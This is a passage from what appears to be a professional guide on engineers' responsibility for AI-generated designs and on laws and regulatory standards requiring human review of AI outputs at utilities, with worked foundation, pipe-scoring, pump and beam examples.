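The comparisons might matter less if every engineer could reproduce the output without AI, which is a condition in the guidelines of the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors. Its purpose is clear, since an engineer who could have produced the design herself understands it and is not using AI to work beyond her competence.

The condition requires the engineer to be able to reproduce the output, but not to do so every time. She may use conventional software, including for a finite element analysis that no one could do by hand, because the board excludes only AI programs.

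Variation between AI runs is a problem only if reproducing a design means obtaining an identical one. Suppose one run gives a footing 2.5 metres square and the next gives one 2.6 metres square with less reinforcement, and both satisfy the code. Two human engineers' designs would differ by as much, so nearly everyone would fail a test that demanded the same dimensions. It is more sensible to test whether the engineer can start from the same data and show, without AI, that the design she is sealing is sound. She also needs to keep the AI output for that design, because she may never be able to generate it again.

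Some variation between runs is more concerning. If one run derives a safe bearing pressure of 150 kilopascals from the borehole logs and another derives 220, the runs differ on the ground conditions, not just on how to build there. The engineer should resolve that difference from the soil data before she accepts either design, because picking the run she prefers would not count as reproduction.

In large optimisation problems, an engineer may be able to check a design even though she cannot repeat the search that found it. A concrete raft with 60 possible pile positions, for example, has 2⁶⁰ possible arrangements, or about a billion billion. She cannot try them all, and she cannot settle each position separately because the piles share the load through the raft. She can, however, enter the AI's chosen arrangement into a conventional program and find the load on every pile. This reproduces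 the evidence that the arrangement is safe, but not that it is the cheapest. If her report describes the foundation as the lowest-cost solution, she should remove the claim or explain where it came from.

The hardest cases are those in which AI is better than the engineer, and they are becoming common. In 2023 researchers found that GPT-4 could score about 75 per cent on the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, which Kassabian and Lim describe as potentially a pass, and AI models have improved a great deal since. But if AI finds a clever pile arrangement that the engineer would never have thought of, she can still analyse it once she has seen it, and in that sense she can still reproduce the result.

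If AI predicts settlement from patterns in thousands of past projects, more accurately than any standard method, and the engineer has no other way to reach the same figure, North Carolina's condition would stop her from relying on the better prediction. She could still investigate or strengthen the design when AI predicts much more settlement than her conventional calculation does, and keep the conventional figure when it predicts less. This captures some of the safety benefit and leaves a design she can justify without AI, but the client pays for concrete that may not be needed.

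Kassabian and Lim ask when it will become unethical *not* to use AI. They draw an analogy with self-driving cars, arguing that once a technology is demonstrably better than most people, people will die if it is refused. In the long run, this is a serious objection to the reproducibility condition. A board could answer it by accepting strong evidence of a tool's past accuracy in place of reproduction. But then the engineer would be vouching for the tool's record more than for her own understanding, and she would have trouble answering a colleague's questions about why the design is right. North Carolina does not accept past accuracy as a substitute, and no other board's guidance clearly does.

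### A foundation design delivered overnight

Suppose an experienced foundation engineer is working on a three-storey clinic. At six in the evening she gives the column loads, the architect's drawings and the logs of six boreholes to an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself. By seven the next morning the agent has delivered a complete design for 24 shallow footings, with calculations, drawings and specifications.

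The agent has assumed a safe bearing pressure of 150 kilopascals. The heaviest column carries 900 kilonewtons, so it needs 6 square metres of footing (900 ÷ 150), and the agent has made that footing 2.5 metres square, or 6.25 square metres. The arithmetic is correct throughout. But the sixth borehole shows soft clay two metres below the footings, and the agent has treated the ground there like the stiff soil in the other five, so one corner of the clinic could settle more than the rest.

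What she should have done depends on which comparison she accepts:

| | AI as software | AI as a junior engineer | AI as an outside designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Verify the loads and logs; know what the agent does badly | Read the logs; set the settlement limit, the codes and the foundation types to compare | Form her own view of the ground and choose the foundation type |
| During the run | Nothing | Approve the soil profile, then the foundation type, before the agent goes on | Nothing that the agent does counts as her design |
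| After the run | Check the assumptions and results in detail | Challenge the choices, order changes and check the result | Complete her own design and compare it with the agent's |

In the software column, only the morning check can catch the clay. A good engineer may well catch it, but she has to go back to the logs, because everything after the wrong assumption is consistent with that assumption. If she had read the logs the evening before, she would have known about the clay and could have told the agent to compare piles, or to pause after drawing up a soil profile, when the error would have taken a minute to correct.

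Suppose instead that she did none of this beforehand, checks the package for two hours, misses nothing else, and wants to correct the corner footings and seal the drawings by lunchtime. Under NSPE's definition she was not involved in the design and development, and correcting one corner hardly changes that. In California she has a reasonable case for sealing the drawings, provided that she also reviewed the choice of shallow footings and can explain to a competent colleague why she did not use piles. In North Carolina she would have difficulty making that case. Tripp reprints a ten-question test of responsible charge by Stacey Smith, a former member of the state's board. She fails at least two of the questions, because she was not involved from start to finish and did not spend enough time during the work to understand its details.

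Her one good reply is that the final product is the one she seals, so she can treat the overnight package as work in progress. This is convincing if she then works as though the design were still open. She would write down her own criteria, decide afresh whether shallow footings suit the ground, have the agent develop the alternatives it left out, and reject the whole scheme if piles turn out better. She would then have directed a design that happened to begin with an AI proposal. The reply is much less convincing if the sealed drawings match the seven o'clock files except at one corner. Any records she keeps will show which of these happened.

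It is simpler to avoid the argument. An engineer who wants to be safe in all these jurisdictions could work as follows:

- **Before:** read the borehole logs, decide whether they are adequate, and write a short brief that sets the loads, codes, settlement limit and foundation types to compare. She should also have tried the agent on a project whose answer she knows.
- **During:** make the agent stop for approval at the soil profile and again at the choice of foundation, even if it then waits until morning. These are the decisions that a later check is least likely to reopen.
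- **After:** check the design by a method that does not depend on the agent, make sure that she could justify it without AI, and record what she changed or rejected along the way.

The two stops might add a day to a design that used to take weeks. If a firm's deadlines don't allow even that delay, its engineers should not promise to seal whatever arrives overnight.

The engineer needs the competence to do all this herself. In Case 94-8, which the ethics board retold in its CD-ROM opinion, a contractor hired a chemical engineer with no apparent training in foundations to design structural footings. The board held that it would be unethical for the engineer to design them. With an excellent AI agent, he could have produced a design, but he could not have told whether the soft clay mattered.

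If the client instead runs the agent and sends the engineer the finished package to seal, she is in much the same position as the engineer in the utility case, and may not even have the borehole logs. She can decline, or accept the whole design commission, with the data, the fee and the freedom to choose piles. She should not accept a fee for just two hours of checking and a stamp.

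## Writing a human review requirement into law

Many engineers at Californian utilities are exempt from licensing, so a legislature that wants a person to review AI decisions there has to put the duty on the utility. State Senator Jerry McNerney tried this in 2026 with SB 1011, a bill on AI in gas and electric utilities. The bill failed, but it went through three very different versions in about three months, and anyone drafting a similar law can learn from all of them.

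McNerney introduced the bill on 10 February, and the Senate amended it on 22 April and 18 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026). Three committees passed it. On 28 May, before the full Senate voted, McNerney had it moved to the inactive file, and it died there when the deadline for action passed on 31 August.

### The February version

The first version, which the Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists (2026) reprinted for its March meeting, barred a utility from acting on any output of a "high-risk automated decision system" until a person had reviewed and approved it. If the output was an "engineering decision", that person had to be a licensed engineer. High-risk systems included those that issued switching actions, changed operating limits, prioritised wildfire work or edited the maps and asset registers that engineers rely on. These systems could support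 decisions but not carry out operational actions themselves.

Under the definition, an engineering decision had to affect the design, operation, maintenance or configuration of utility infrastructure, and it had to be one that a licensed engineer must perform or that is subject to a licensed engineer's review. The board's staff thought this matched the common understanding of the term. But a utility could have pointed to its licensing exemption and argued that no law requires a licensed engineer to set the voltage on its circuits, so an AI system's voltage settings were not engineering decisions and any employee could approve them. The regulator could reasonably have replied that this reading would leave the clause with very little effect on electrical work. A drafter can avoid the dispute by listing the decisions and stating that they need a licensed reviewer even where the licensing exemption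 applies.

Even when the clause applied, it required only approval at the end, so an engineer could have satisfied it without being in responsible charge of the work.

The bill's recordkeeping rules were better. Utilities had to log every output and review, including the model and its version, the source of its training data, the reviewer's identity and what the reviewer approved, changed or rejected. The log also had timestamps, which can show how quickly engineers approved outputs. If one engineer approved 300 switching plans between 2:00 and 2:10, she spent an average of two seconds on each. But the log did not have to include reviewers' reasons or the checks they made, and the bill left blank the number of years utilities had to keep the records.

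Each utility also had to send its regulator an annual report with an updated risk assessment, the system's performance against a baseline, near misses and incidents, and "any human-override statistics". The utility did not have to count its AI outputs or its reviews. A report of 40 overrides could therefore mean that engineers had changed or rejected 20 per cent of 200 reviewed outputs or 0.02 per cent of 200,000, and the regulator could not tell which without checking the logs. Because the requirement said "any", a utility that compiled no override statistics could also argue that it had none to report.

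The bill gave a utility 24 hours to report an incident that a high-risk system had contributed to, such as an outage affecting more than 500 customers, and 30 days to explain the cause, including what the human reviewers had done. Private utilities that broke the law faced existing penalties under the Public Utilities Code. Publicly owned utilities had to certify each year that they were complying, but the bill set no penalty for them.

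### Equipment that cannot wait for approval

The Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026) found that the bill's definition of high risk would cover reclosers, which are switches that cut the current on a power line when they sense a fault and restore it if the fault clears. The definition would also cover wildfire models, valves that shut off gas automatically in an earthquake, and the control systems that utilities use to monitor the grid. Many of these contain no AI. Having to wait for an engineer would make a recloser useless and a gas valve dangerous.

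The bill also required 18 months of testing outside live operation, unless the regulator set another period, and did not clearly exempt equipment already in service. The California Municipal Utilities Association called the bill a de facto ban for publicly owned utilities, which was accurate for equipment like this.

McNerney argued that AI systems make mistakes that could cause equipment failures, outages or life-threatening hazards if nobody checks them. The California Federation of Labor Unions, a co-sponsor, added that a small error in a map or system record can lead to a serious accident (Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, *Energy*, 2026). Such errors are the strongest argument for prior approval. If an AI system deletes a valve from a gas map, nothing may happen until a repair crew relies on the map months later, so an engineer has plenty of time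 to check the change first. The February version of the bill treated that edit the same as tripping a recloser.

A narrower bill could have required a licensed engineer to approve a recloser's settings, which are chosen in advance, and let the device operate on its own within them. The energy committee instead suggested regulating AI models rather than automated systems in general, and having the California Public Utilities Commission write the standards. It passed the bill 13 to 3 on that understanding.

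### Four conditions for a real review

The privacy committee described the amended bill as "an entirely new approach". The April text, which the Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists (2026) reprinted for its May meeting, gave the commission until 1 January 2028 to adopt standards for private utilities' use of AI. Publicly owned utilities would adopt policies consistent with those standards. The amendments removed the definition of an engineering decision, the licensed reviewer, the log and the annual report. They kept a legislative finding that licensed engineers' judgment is essential to safe utility operations. The board's staff noted this with approval, but a finding does not require a utility to employ or consult anyone.

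In return, the April text added something the February version had lacked, a description of what makes a review real. The commission's standards had to ensure that reviewers:

1. had relevant expertise in the area of operations that the AI affected
2. had enough information, time and access to data to evaluate the output meaningfully
3. could reject, change or defer it without suffering for doing so
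4. did not work under a process, performance target or operational pressure that made rejection "functionally impractical"

Only the April version contained these criteria. They are among the most useful wording in the bill's history, because an inspector could check most of them without deciding whether any particular approval was right. She could look at reviewers' qualifications and rostered hours, and find out what happened to the last five people who rejected an output. For the fourth criterion, she could try the reviewer's software. If approval takes one click and rejection takes a written justification and a supervisor's signature, the software discourages rejection.

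The criteria have gaps. The first requires neither a licence nor any knowledge of AI. Not requiring a licence is sensible for a control room, where an experienced operator may be the best reviewer, but less so for a substation design. A reviewer who meets all four criteria can also still miss the error.

The same version required a utility to show in its workforce plan that it kept enough people in each reviewing job to prevent review from being "rendered nominal by understaffing". This put the burden of proof on the utility. If a plan assigned two engineers to 4,000 outputs a week, the commission could have asked, before the system went live, how they would review them all.

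Other parts of the April text were loosely drafted. The February version required approval of each output, but this one mostly referred to approval of an AI model, or of its "deployment and use", so a utility might approve a model once and then let it make a million decisions. The four criteria do mention outputs, so the drafters probably had individual decisions in mind at least sometimes. Another clause directed the commission to identify steps to ensure that AI models "do not impact" safety, affordability and reliability, which, read literally, also rules out improving them.

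### What the May amendments removed

The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Energy* (2026) explains the last round of changes, which the committee adopted on 14 May. The committee removed the four criteria and the workforce plan requirement to give the commission more flexibility and reduce the state's costs. It estimated that the commission's ongoing costs under the amended bill would probably be in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which utility customers would pay.

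In the May text, included in the September papers of the Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists (2026), utilities had to maintain enough staff for "meaningful" human review, "as determined by the commission". The commission also had to set review requirements for any use of AI that was high risk, safety sensitive or likely to have a material operational impact. The bill defined none of these terms. (Plain-text copies of the May version lose the strikeouts and print the deleted criteria next to the new wording, so the criteria can seem to have survived.)

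A legislature could reasonably leave this to a regulator. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Energy* (2026) points out that AI models differ widely and that the commission might need to judge the right level of review case by case. It also reports early signs that AI tools have reduced the number of fires started by utility equipment, so a review rule that slowed these tools could lead to more deaths as well as added expense. A commission can hear evidence on such questions and change its standards faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

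But the four criteria would not have stopped the commission from doing any of that, because they set no number of reviews and no fixed position for the reviewer. They would only have prevented a utility from counting an approval as a review if the approver had no time to read the output or no real power to reject it. Without the criteria, the commission could have adopted the same conditions or much weaker ones and still complied with the bill. If the aim was to save money, it made more sense to cut the workforce plan than the criteria.

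The amendments did not win over the opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce still objected that the definition of an AI model was broad enough to include outage management and power plant control systems that utilities have used for decades. This objection was weaker than in February, because the commission could have set light requirements for old equipment, although utilities would still have had to disclose it. The Southern California Public Power Authority complained that every publicly owned utility would need an AI policy whether or not it used AI. The complaint was fair, and limiting the requirement to utilities that use AI would have resolved it. The floor analysis also lists the engineers' licensing board as an opponent, but the board's own papers record its position as "Watch".

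### Two other Californian bills

SB 1011 was McNerney's second attempt. The first, SB 833, covered state agencies that use AI to run or control access to critical infrastructure such as dams and water systems. The Senate passed it 37 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Critical infrastructure* (2025). DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* that it stalled in the Assembly in 2025. It was still before the Assembly's appropriations committee in April 2026.

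SB 833 required a person to monitor the system in real time and approve each action before it took effect. It addressed the recloser problem by letting the agency review the system's actions periodically instead if prior approval would be "substantially disruptive". The text in AGORA's *California SB 833* (2025) leaves that judgment to the agency's own oversight staff. It does not define disruption, require a written reason or set how often periodic reviews must happen. An agency could move a slow, consequential decision, such as a reservoir release plan, to an annual review because approvals were a nuisance. A tighter exception would apply only where the action has to happen faster than a person can respond, and would require the regulator to approve each use of the exception.

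SB 1248, by Senator Christopher Cabaldon, concerned state agencies that use automated systems to award benefits and professional licences. It could have affected how the licensing board processes engineers' applications, but it did not cover engineers' own use of AI in design work. The bill would have required a person to review any output that supported refusing an applicant before the agency acted on it. Employees or other authorised people would also have had to verify outputs that might materially affect services, and agencies would have had to run periodic quality checks on all outputs or a statistically valid sample. The Senate's appropriations committee held the bill in May, and it too got no further by the August deadline.

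Its rule on refusals protects applicants, who suffer most when the system wrongly refuses them. An engineering law would usually need to reverse that rule. If a model wrongly recommends replacing a gas main, the mistake wastes money, but if it wrongly reports that the main is sound, the mistake can kill someone, and nobody is likely to complain about the result beforehand.

### Two requirements with legal force

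Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

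In infrastructure, these duties cover AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A system that monitors water pressure to prevent accidents would probably be covered, but a model that ranks pipes for next year's inspections might not. The duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for these uses to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A utility should check the Act's current consolidated text before relying on either date.

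Article 14 resembles SB 1011's April criteria, but it puts much of the burden on the developer, who can build in a stop control that a utility could not easily add later. It also differs in not requiring anyone to approve each output, so an operator who monitors a grid program and can interrupt it may be enough. The Act does not expressly require reviewers to have sufficient time, though "support" could be read to include time.

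The US Food and Drug Administration has taken a stricter position for drug manufacturing. In an April 2026 warning letter, it said that an authorised person must clear any AI output used in manufacturing quality work. The agency relied on existing rules rather than a new AI statute. These rules require each manufacturer to have a quality unit that approves or rejects the procedures and specifications affecting a drug, including any written by AI. A warning letter is not binding, but these rules are, and the agency can ask a court to seize drugs made in breach of them.

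This is probably the easiest kind of requirement to enforce, because the reviewer, the approval step and the penalty all existed before the AI. An engineering regulator could do much the same wherever a drawing already needs a seal. It would be harder in an exempt utility, where the law may not name anyone who must approve the AI's output.

### Five choices for a drafter

The table shows how each text handles the choices that decide whether a review requirement can be enforced.

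| Text | Which decisions | Which reviewer | When | Evidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1011, February | Every output of a high-risk automated system | Any person; a licensed engineer for engineering decisions | Before effect | Log of outputs and reviews; annual report | Existing penalties for private utilities; none stated for public ones |
| SB 1011, April | Uses set by the commission, including models that act without approval | Staff who meet four criteria | For the commission to decide | Compliance plan, workforce plan, records on request | Ban on the model; breach of commission orders is a crime |
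| SB 1011, May | High-risk, safety-sensitive or operationally important uses | For the commission to decide | For the commission to decide | Compliance plan, records on request | As in April |
| SB 833 | Actions of AI that state agencies use in critical infrastructure | Any person, under trained oversight staff | Before effect, or periodically if approval is too disruptive | Annual assessment | None stated |
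| SB 1248 | Refusals and outputs that materially affect services | Any person for refusals; an employee or authorised person for other outputs | Before effect, plus periodic checks | A means of recording or disclosing material use | None stated |
| EU AI Act | Safety components in listed infrastructure | Competent, trained people with authority | During use | System logs | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
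| FDA position | AI outputs in drug manufacturing quality work | Authorised person | Before use | Existing quality records | Enforcement under existing drug law |

None of these texts is a good model for a utility as it stands. The February version of SB 1011 has the best evidence rules and the April version has the best description of a reviewer, but neither handles fast equipment well. A clause that combined them might read:

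> A utility shall not put into effect an AI-generated change to a protection setting, an operating limit or a safety record until a licensed engineer has approved the change in writing. The utility shall give the engineer the data and time needed to check the change, and shall not penalise her for rejecting it. Equipment may act automatically within limits that a licensed engineer has approved. The utility shall record each output, the reviewer, the review's start and end times, the decision and the reasons. It shall report each year how many outputs it received and how many its engineers reviewed, changed and rejected. Each unapproved change and each missing record is a separate violation.

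Under this clause, a recloser can trip without human review, but an AI system needs review before it can make the recloser less sensitive or remove a valve from the gas map. The clause penalizes missing records because a utility could otherwise hide an unreviewed change by not logging it. Naming the decisions that require review also avoids the argument about who is exempt from licensing, although a regulator would have to update the list as utilities found new uses for AI.

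The approved limits would be the hardest part to get right. Suppose a program makes 1,000 voltage changes a month and an engineer has approved a range for each transformer. She no longer reviews each change, so every setting in the range has to be safe, including in combination with the settings on neighbouring transformers. If she approves a very wide range to save herself trouble, the utility will comply with the law while the program makes nearly all the decisions. The regulator would need to inspect the limits as well as the approvals, and require a new approval whenever a software update or a change to the network undermines the reasoning behind the limits.

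## Deciding how much review each output needs

In a single morning, a water utility's AI systems might reword an inspection report, score 10,000 lengths of pipe and adjust a pump every few seconds. An engineer can read the whole report before it goes out. She cannot give 10,000 scores the same attention, and each pump adjustment takes effect before she could look at it. She therefore has to sort the outputs before she reviews any of them:

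1. List the decisions that AI touches.
2. Rate the worst harm that an error in each could plausibly cause.
3. Ask whether somebody can fully verify the output before anyone acts on it.
4. Assign a level of review and write down the reason.

The list should name decisions rather than software, because engineers can use the same language model to tidy a letter and to draft a chlorine plant's operating instructions. It should also cover the use of unapproved tools. NCSEA, the US structural engineers' national council, warns in the introduction to its sample AI policy that unclear rules often lead employees to use personal chatbots. Asking staff what they use will probably reveal more tools than checking software licences.

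Surveyors already have to keep a similar list. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), a mandatory standard for the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, requires firms to register each AI system that materially affects their services, with its purpose and next review date.

The second and third steps largely settle the fourth:

| | An engineer can verify the output before use | She cannot |
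|---|---|---|
| **An error would do little harm** | Whoever signs the work reads it | Validate the system and sample its outputs |
| **An error could injure or kill** | Full check and prior approval, plus a second engineer if the risk is high | Approve limits within which every action is safe, or keep AI out of the decision |

An engineer at a utility can use these questions from the Engineers and Geoscientists BC advisory on AI to decide whether she can verify an output. Could she have produced the same result by conventional methods? Has the supplier validated the tool, and can she see the validation results? Who is qualified to validate it for this particular use, and how often? If nobody at the utility knows the answers, she should treat the output as one she cannot verify.

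### Rating the harm

British Columbia has the most detailed method for the second step. Under Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Guide to the Standard for Documented Risk Assessments* (2026), an engineer assesses the risk in writing before the work starts. She identifies the hazards, rates them, and decides whether to avoid, mitigate, transfer or accept each risk. This assessment determines how extensive the checks must be, who is qualified to make them, and whether a second engineer must review the work.

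The regulator's guide includes a sample matrix that calculates risk by multiplying severity, from 1 (insignificant) to 5 (several deaths), by likelihood, from 1 (about once in 500 years) to 5 (every year). A weakness for AI work is that an improbable disaster gets the same score, 5, as a trivial harm that happens every year. Likelihood is also what the engineer knows least about, because a new model has no long failure record. It is safer to sort outputs by severity first, and to let a low likelihood reduce the review only when test results support it. The regulator similarly requires independent review of structural designs, except for some houses, whatever the risk assessment finds.

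The engineer should rate the risk of the whole stream of outputs, not of each output alone. A system that adjusts a pump every ten seconds makes 8,640 adjustments a day. Even if each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, about six will be wrong each week.

It also matters whether the engineer rates the risk before or after counting the safeguards. The regulator's 2026 guide lets engineers use the risk remaining after mitigation to guide their decisions about checks. But Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Guide to the Standard for Documented Independent Review of High-Risk Professional Activities* (2021, revised 2023) bases the need for independent review on the risk before mitigation. The older approach suits AI better. Under the newer one, a utility could rate its dam gate program as moderate risk because an engineer reviews it, then use that rating to cut the review. The regulator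 updated its other quality guides alongside the new one, according to Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *New Quality Management Guide on Risk Assessments Published* (2026), so engineers in British Columbia should check the current wording.

A firm may assess a type of work once instead of assessing every output, provided it defines what the assessment covers, but it cannot use one assessment for all its work. It may reassess repetitive work at intervals it sets in writing. Each reassessment must consider what has changed, and a new version of an AI model should count as a change even if the supplier calls it minor.

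### When a second engineer must review

In British Columbia, a second engineer must finish reviewing high-risk work before anyone relies on it. The engineer examines the concept and approach as well as the documents. This review is in addition to the ordinary checks.

A colleague at the same firm can review familiar work, but Engineers and Geoscientists BC usually expects an outside reviewer for high-risk work that involves new and emerging technology. Its reason is that colleagues tend to share experience and habits. It is debatable whether an ordinary concrete water tank becomes new technology because AI designed it. Even so, if everyone at the firm uses the same AI tool, they may also have stopped noticing the same faults, which is a good reason to choose an outsider who doesn't use it.

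### AI that stays fixed and AI that changes

A test of an AI system is useful only if the utility keeps using the version that passed. Engineers and Geoscientists BC therefore distinguishes static AI from dynamic AI. Developers train, test and lock a static system, after which the same input always gives the same output. A dynamic system keeps learning while in use.

Suppose a dynamic leak detector passes its test in March. Busy operators then dismiss a run of real leaks as false alarms, and the detector learns from their responses. By June it may ignore leaks of that kind, so the March test is no longer good evidence of how it performs. Engineers may therefore have to validate a dynamic system's output at each use.

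That is feasible for a monthly report but not for a system that acts every ten seconds. For such a system, the utility can lock the version that runs the equipment and let a separate copy learn. Engineers test the copy in simulation and install it only if it passes.

Fixed systems need retesting too. Small changes in the input can produce unexpectedly large changes in the output, so the tests should include slightly altered inputs. The pipe network also changes while the model stays the same. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, warns that models can lose accuracy on data unlike their training data. For example, a model trained on cast-iron mains may score plastic ones inaccurately.

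Commercial language models fit neither category well because, as CISA notes, developers usually build some randomness into even a locked model. One good calculation from such a model is little evidence that the next will be good, so an engineer has to check each one.

### How much the engineer knows about the model

In Newfoundland and Labrador, the evidence an engineer needs depends on the type of tool. For an in-house model, PEGNL expects her to show where the data came from, how she verified the data and the outputs, and how a qualified professional reviewed the results.

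An engineer using a tool built on a commercial language model usually can't trace the training data because the developer keeps it private. She must instead show that the supplier is reputable and publishes the tool's limitations, that the tool suits the task, and that any documents it draws on are of good quality.

The extra human review that PEGNL expects for such tools can make up for this gap only if the reviewer can spot a mistake by reading the output. Reviewers can often do this with a foundation report, but not with a pipe score, because a score of 62 looks as plausible as one of 26. A utility should therefore not use a language model to score its pipes unless the scores pass the same tests as an in-house model's.

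An in-house model is not always the better choice either. If the utility trained its own model on only 80 burst pipes, an engineer who knows this can see that the model may be weak, but that does not improve the model.

Many utilities will buy a pipe-scoring product that is neither in-house nor a language model, and PEGNL has no separate category for it. The engineer could ask the supplier for the evidence she would need for an in-house model. She could follow the surveyors' standard, which requires firms to request information about an AI system in writing before they buy it and to record anything the supplier leaves out as a risk.

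### Thousands of pipe scores

The surveyors' standard also addresses whether firms must review every automated or high-volume output, which the engineering regulators leave open. Pullinger and Rowlands say that scrutinising each one is generally neither necessary nor proportionate. Firms must instead check random samples at regular intervals, and they remain accountable for every output, including those they didn't check. The standard doesn't bind engineers, and it sets no sample size.

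Before any sampling, the engineer needs to know whether the model works. She can give it only the data that the utility had three years ago, before anyone acted on its scores, and compare its ranking with the pipes that have burst since. Suppose 60 of the 10,000 pipes have burst, and the model ranked 45 of those in its top 500. A random ranking would have put about three there (5 per cent of 60), so the model is clearly useful. She should then look at the 15 it missed. If 11 of them lie in the same acidic soil, she has found a fault that she can correct or work around.

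Sampling the scores means inspecting pipes, because nobody can tell from a screen whether a score is right. If crews inspect only the top 500, they will find sound pipes that the model scored as bad, but they will miss bad pipes that it scored as sound until those pipes burst. The utility could reserve 50 of its 500 inspections for pipes chosen at random from the other 9,500. It would have to skip 50 pipes that the model ranked as more urgent, but it has few other ways to find these missed pipes early. The right number of random inspections depends on how rare an error the engineer needs to find.

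An engineer should individually review the few dozen mains that supply hospitals or run beneath railways, whatever their scores, rather than rely on sampling.

### Control actions too fast for approval

CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. This advice still allows some automatic control. An engineer can approve a pump's limits in advance, as with a recloser's settings.

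She might let the AI system choose any pump speed that keeps the pressure between 25 and 60 metres of head, provided it changes the speed by no more than 5 per cent a minute. A conventional controller that the AI cannot alter should enforce these limits, using its own pressure sensor. If the AI and the controller shared a faulty sensor, both could register normal pressure even after a main had burst. As with neighbouring transformers, the limits for several pumps must also be safe in combination, which the engineer can test in simulation.

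She then decides when to take control away from the AI. CISA recommends setting thresholds for returning to a non-AI system. The old fixed program could take over whenever the pressure goes out of range or the AI stops responding. Operators should also practise running the pumps by hand, because people who rely on AI can lose that skill.

Alarms are the weakest of these protections because they depend on somebody noticing and acting in time. They are also easy to get wrong. Suppose a fault detector checks 200 pumps every hour and wrongly raises an alarm on 1 per cent of its 4,800 daily readings, producing 48 false alarms a day. If a real fault occurs once a week, operators deal with 336 false alarms for each real one and will soon stop taking them seriously. The engineer should measure this ratio before counting the alarm as a safeguard.

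### Whether an engineer can take responsibility

An engineer can reasonably take responsibility for outputs she has never seen, but she must be careful what she certifies. After the tests above, she can certify that the pipe scores are a reliable basis for choosing next year's inspections, but she cannot use a pipe's score to certify that the pipe itself is in good condition. If a school wants to build over a main and asks about its condition, somebody has to inspect that main.

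Her position is stronger with the pumps. If every speed within the limits is safe, public safety depends on the limits, which she set by ordinary engineering, and the AI only saves electricity. This may also satisfy Engineers and Geoscientists BC, whose 2026 guide repeats its advice about understanding an AI system's reasoning. She arguably doesn't need to know why the AI chose a particular speed if no speed it can choose is dangerous, but the regulator could take a stricter view.

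An engineer should not accept responsibility for an AI's decisions after reviewing only a sample of past ones when a single undetected error could kill someone and no limit on the AI's actions would prevent it. Suppose AI reads a dam's seepage measurements and decides whether to warn the people downstream. Sampling last month's decisions would not protect them if today's is wrong, so a person has to examine each reading that might call for a warning.

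### Six decisions at one water utility

| AI output | Worst plausible result of an error | Review | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of an inspection report | "Possible crack" becomes "no crack" | The engineer who signs compares it with her draft | She can verify all of it in minutes |
| Condition scores for 10,000 pipes | A failing main goes uninspected | Test against past bursts, random inspections, individual review of critical mains | Nobody can verify every score, and most single errors do limited harm |
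| Structural design of a water tank | The tank collapses | Full check, then independent review by a second engineer | An error could kill, and there is time to find it |
| Target chlorine dose | Thousands of people drink unsafe water | Prior approval of each new target; small automatic corrections within approved limits | A new target can wait an hour, but the corrections cannot |
| Pump speed | A main bursts or loses pressure | Approved limits, a separate controller, alarms | The pump has to respond within seconds |
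| Dam gate setting | People downstream drown | Prior approval of each setting, independent review of the control program, a separate limit on gate movement | Nobody can call the water back |

Engineers and Geoscientists BC accepts that AI help with a report's grammar or structure may not need its own record if an engineer then reviews the text. When AI produces results or makes design decisions, the engineer must document its use as fully as if she had done the work herself.

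The utility also has to reassess how much review an output needs when people start using it differently. It may have tested the pipe scores only for choosing which pipes to inspect. If the finance department later uses them to postpone replacing mains, an error could leave a failing pipe in the ground for years, so the original level of review may no longer be enough.

The dam gate needs several kinds of review because approving its settings protects people only from bad settings. On 1 October 2020, a spillway gate at Cleveland Dam in British Columbia lowered unexpectedly and sent a torrent down a river where people were fishing and walking. One person died, and searchers never recovered the body of another. Metro Vancouver, which owns the dam, said the clearest contributing factor was human error in programming the gate's control system. It later added internal alarms to that system, according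 to the case study *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)*.

Having an engineer approve every setting would probably not have prevented this, because the fault was in the program that moved the gate. A second engineer might have found the fault by reviewing the program, and a separate device that limited the gate's speed could have given people more time to leave the river. But a gate that opens too slowly during a flood can endanger the dam, so the engineer would have to approve separate limits for ordinary days and for floods, and decide who may switch between them.

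## Checking an AI output and recording the check

An engineer who decides that an AI-designed floor beam needs a full check can still check it badly, by taking the tempting shortcut of just confirming that each line of the calculation is right.

The beam is steel, spans 8 metres and rests on a support at each end. It carries a dead load of 10 kilonewtons per metre (kN/m), which is the weight of the floor and the beam itself, and an imposed load of 15 kN/m from people and furniture. The AI system adds the two to get 25 kN/m. It then applies the standard formula for the largest bending moment in such a beam, wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the span:

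25 × 8² ÷ 8 = 200 kilonewton-metres (kNm)

It chooses a beam with a design strength of just over 200 kNm. The arithmetic is correct, so a reviewer who checks only the arithmetic will pass it. But a step is missing. US engineers who design by load factors multiply the dead load by 1.2 and the imposed load by 1.6, in case the real loads are heavier than expected:

w = 1.2 × 10 + 1.6 × 15 = 36 kN/m

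M = 36 × 8² ÷ 8 = 288 kNm

The AI's beam has only about 70 per cent of the required strength, but it would probably stand, and nobody would notice the error by looking at the finished floor. Under US steel design rules, engineers count only 90 per cent of a beam's nominal strength, so this beam's nominal strength is about 222 kNm. A fully loaded office would put 200 kNm on it.

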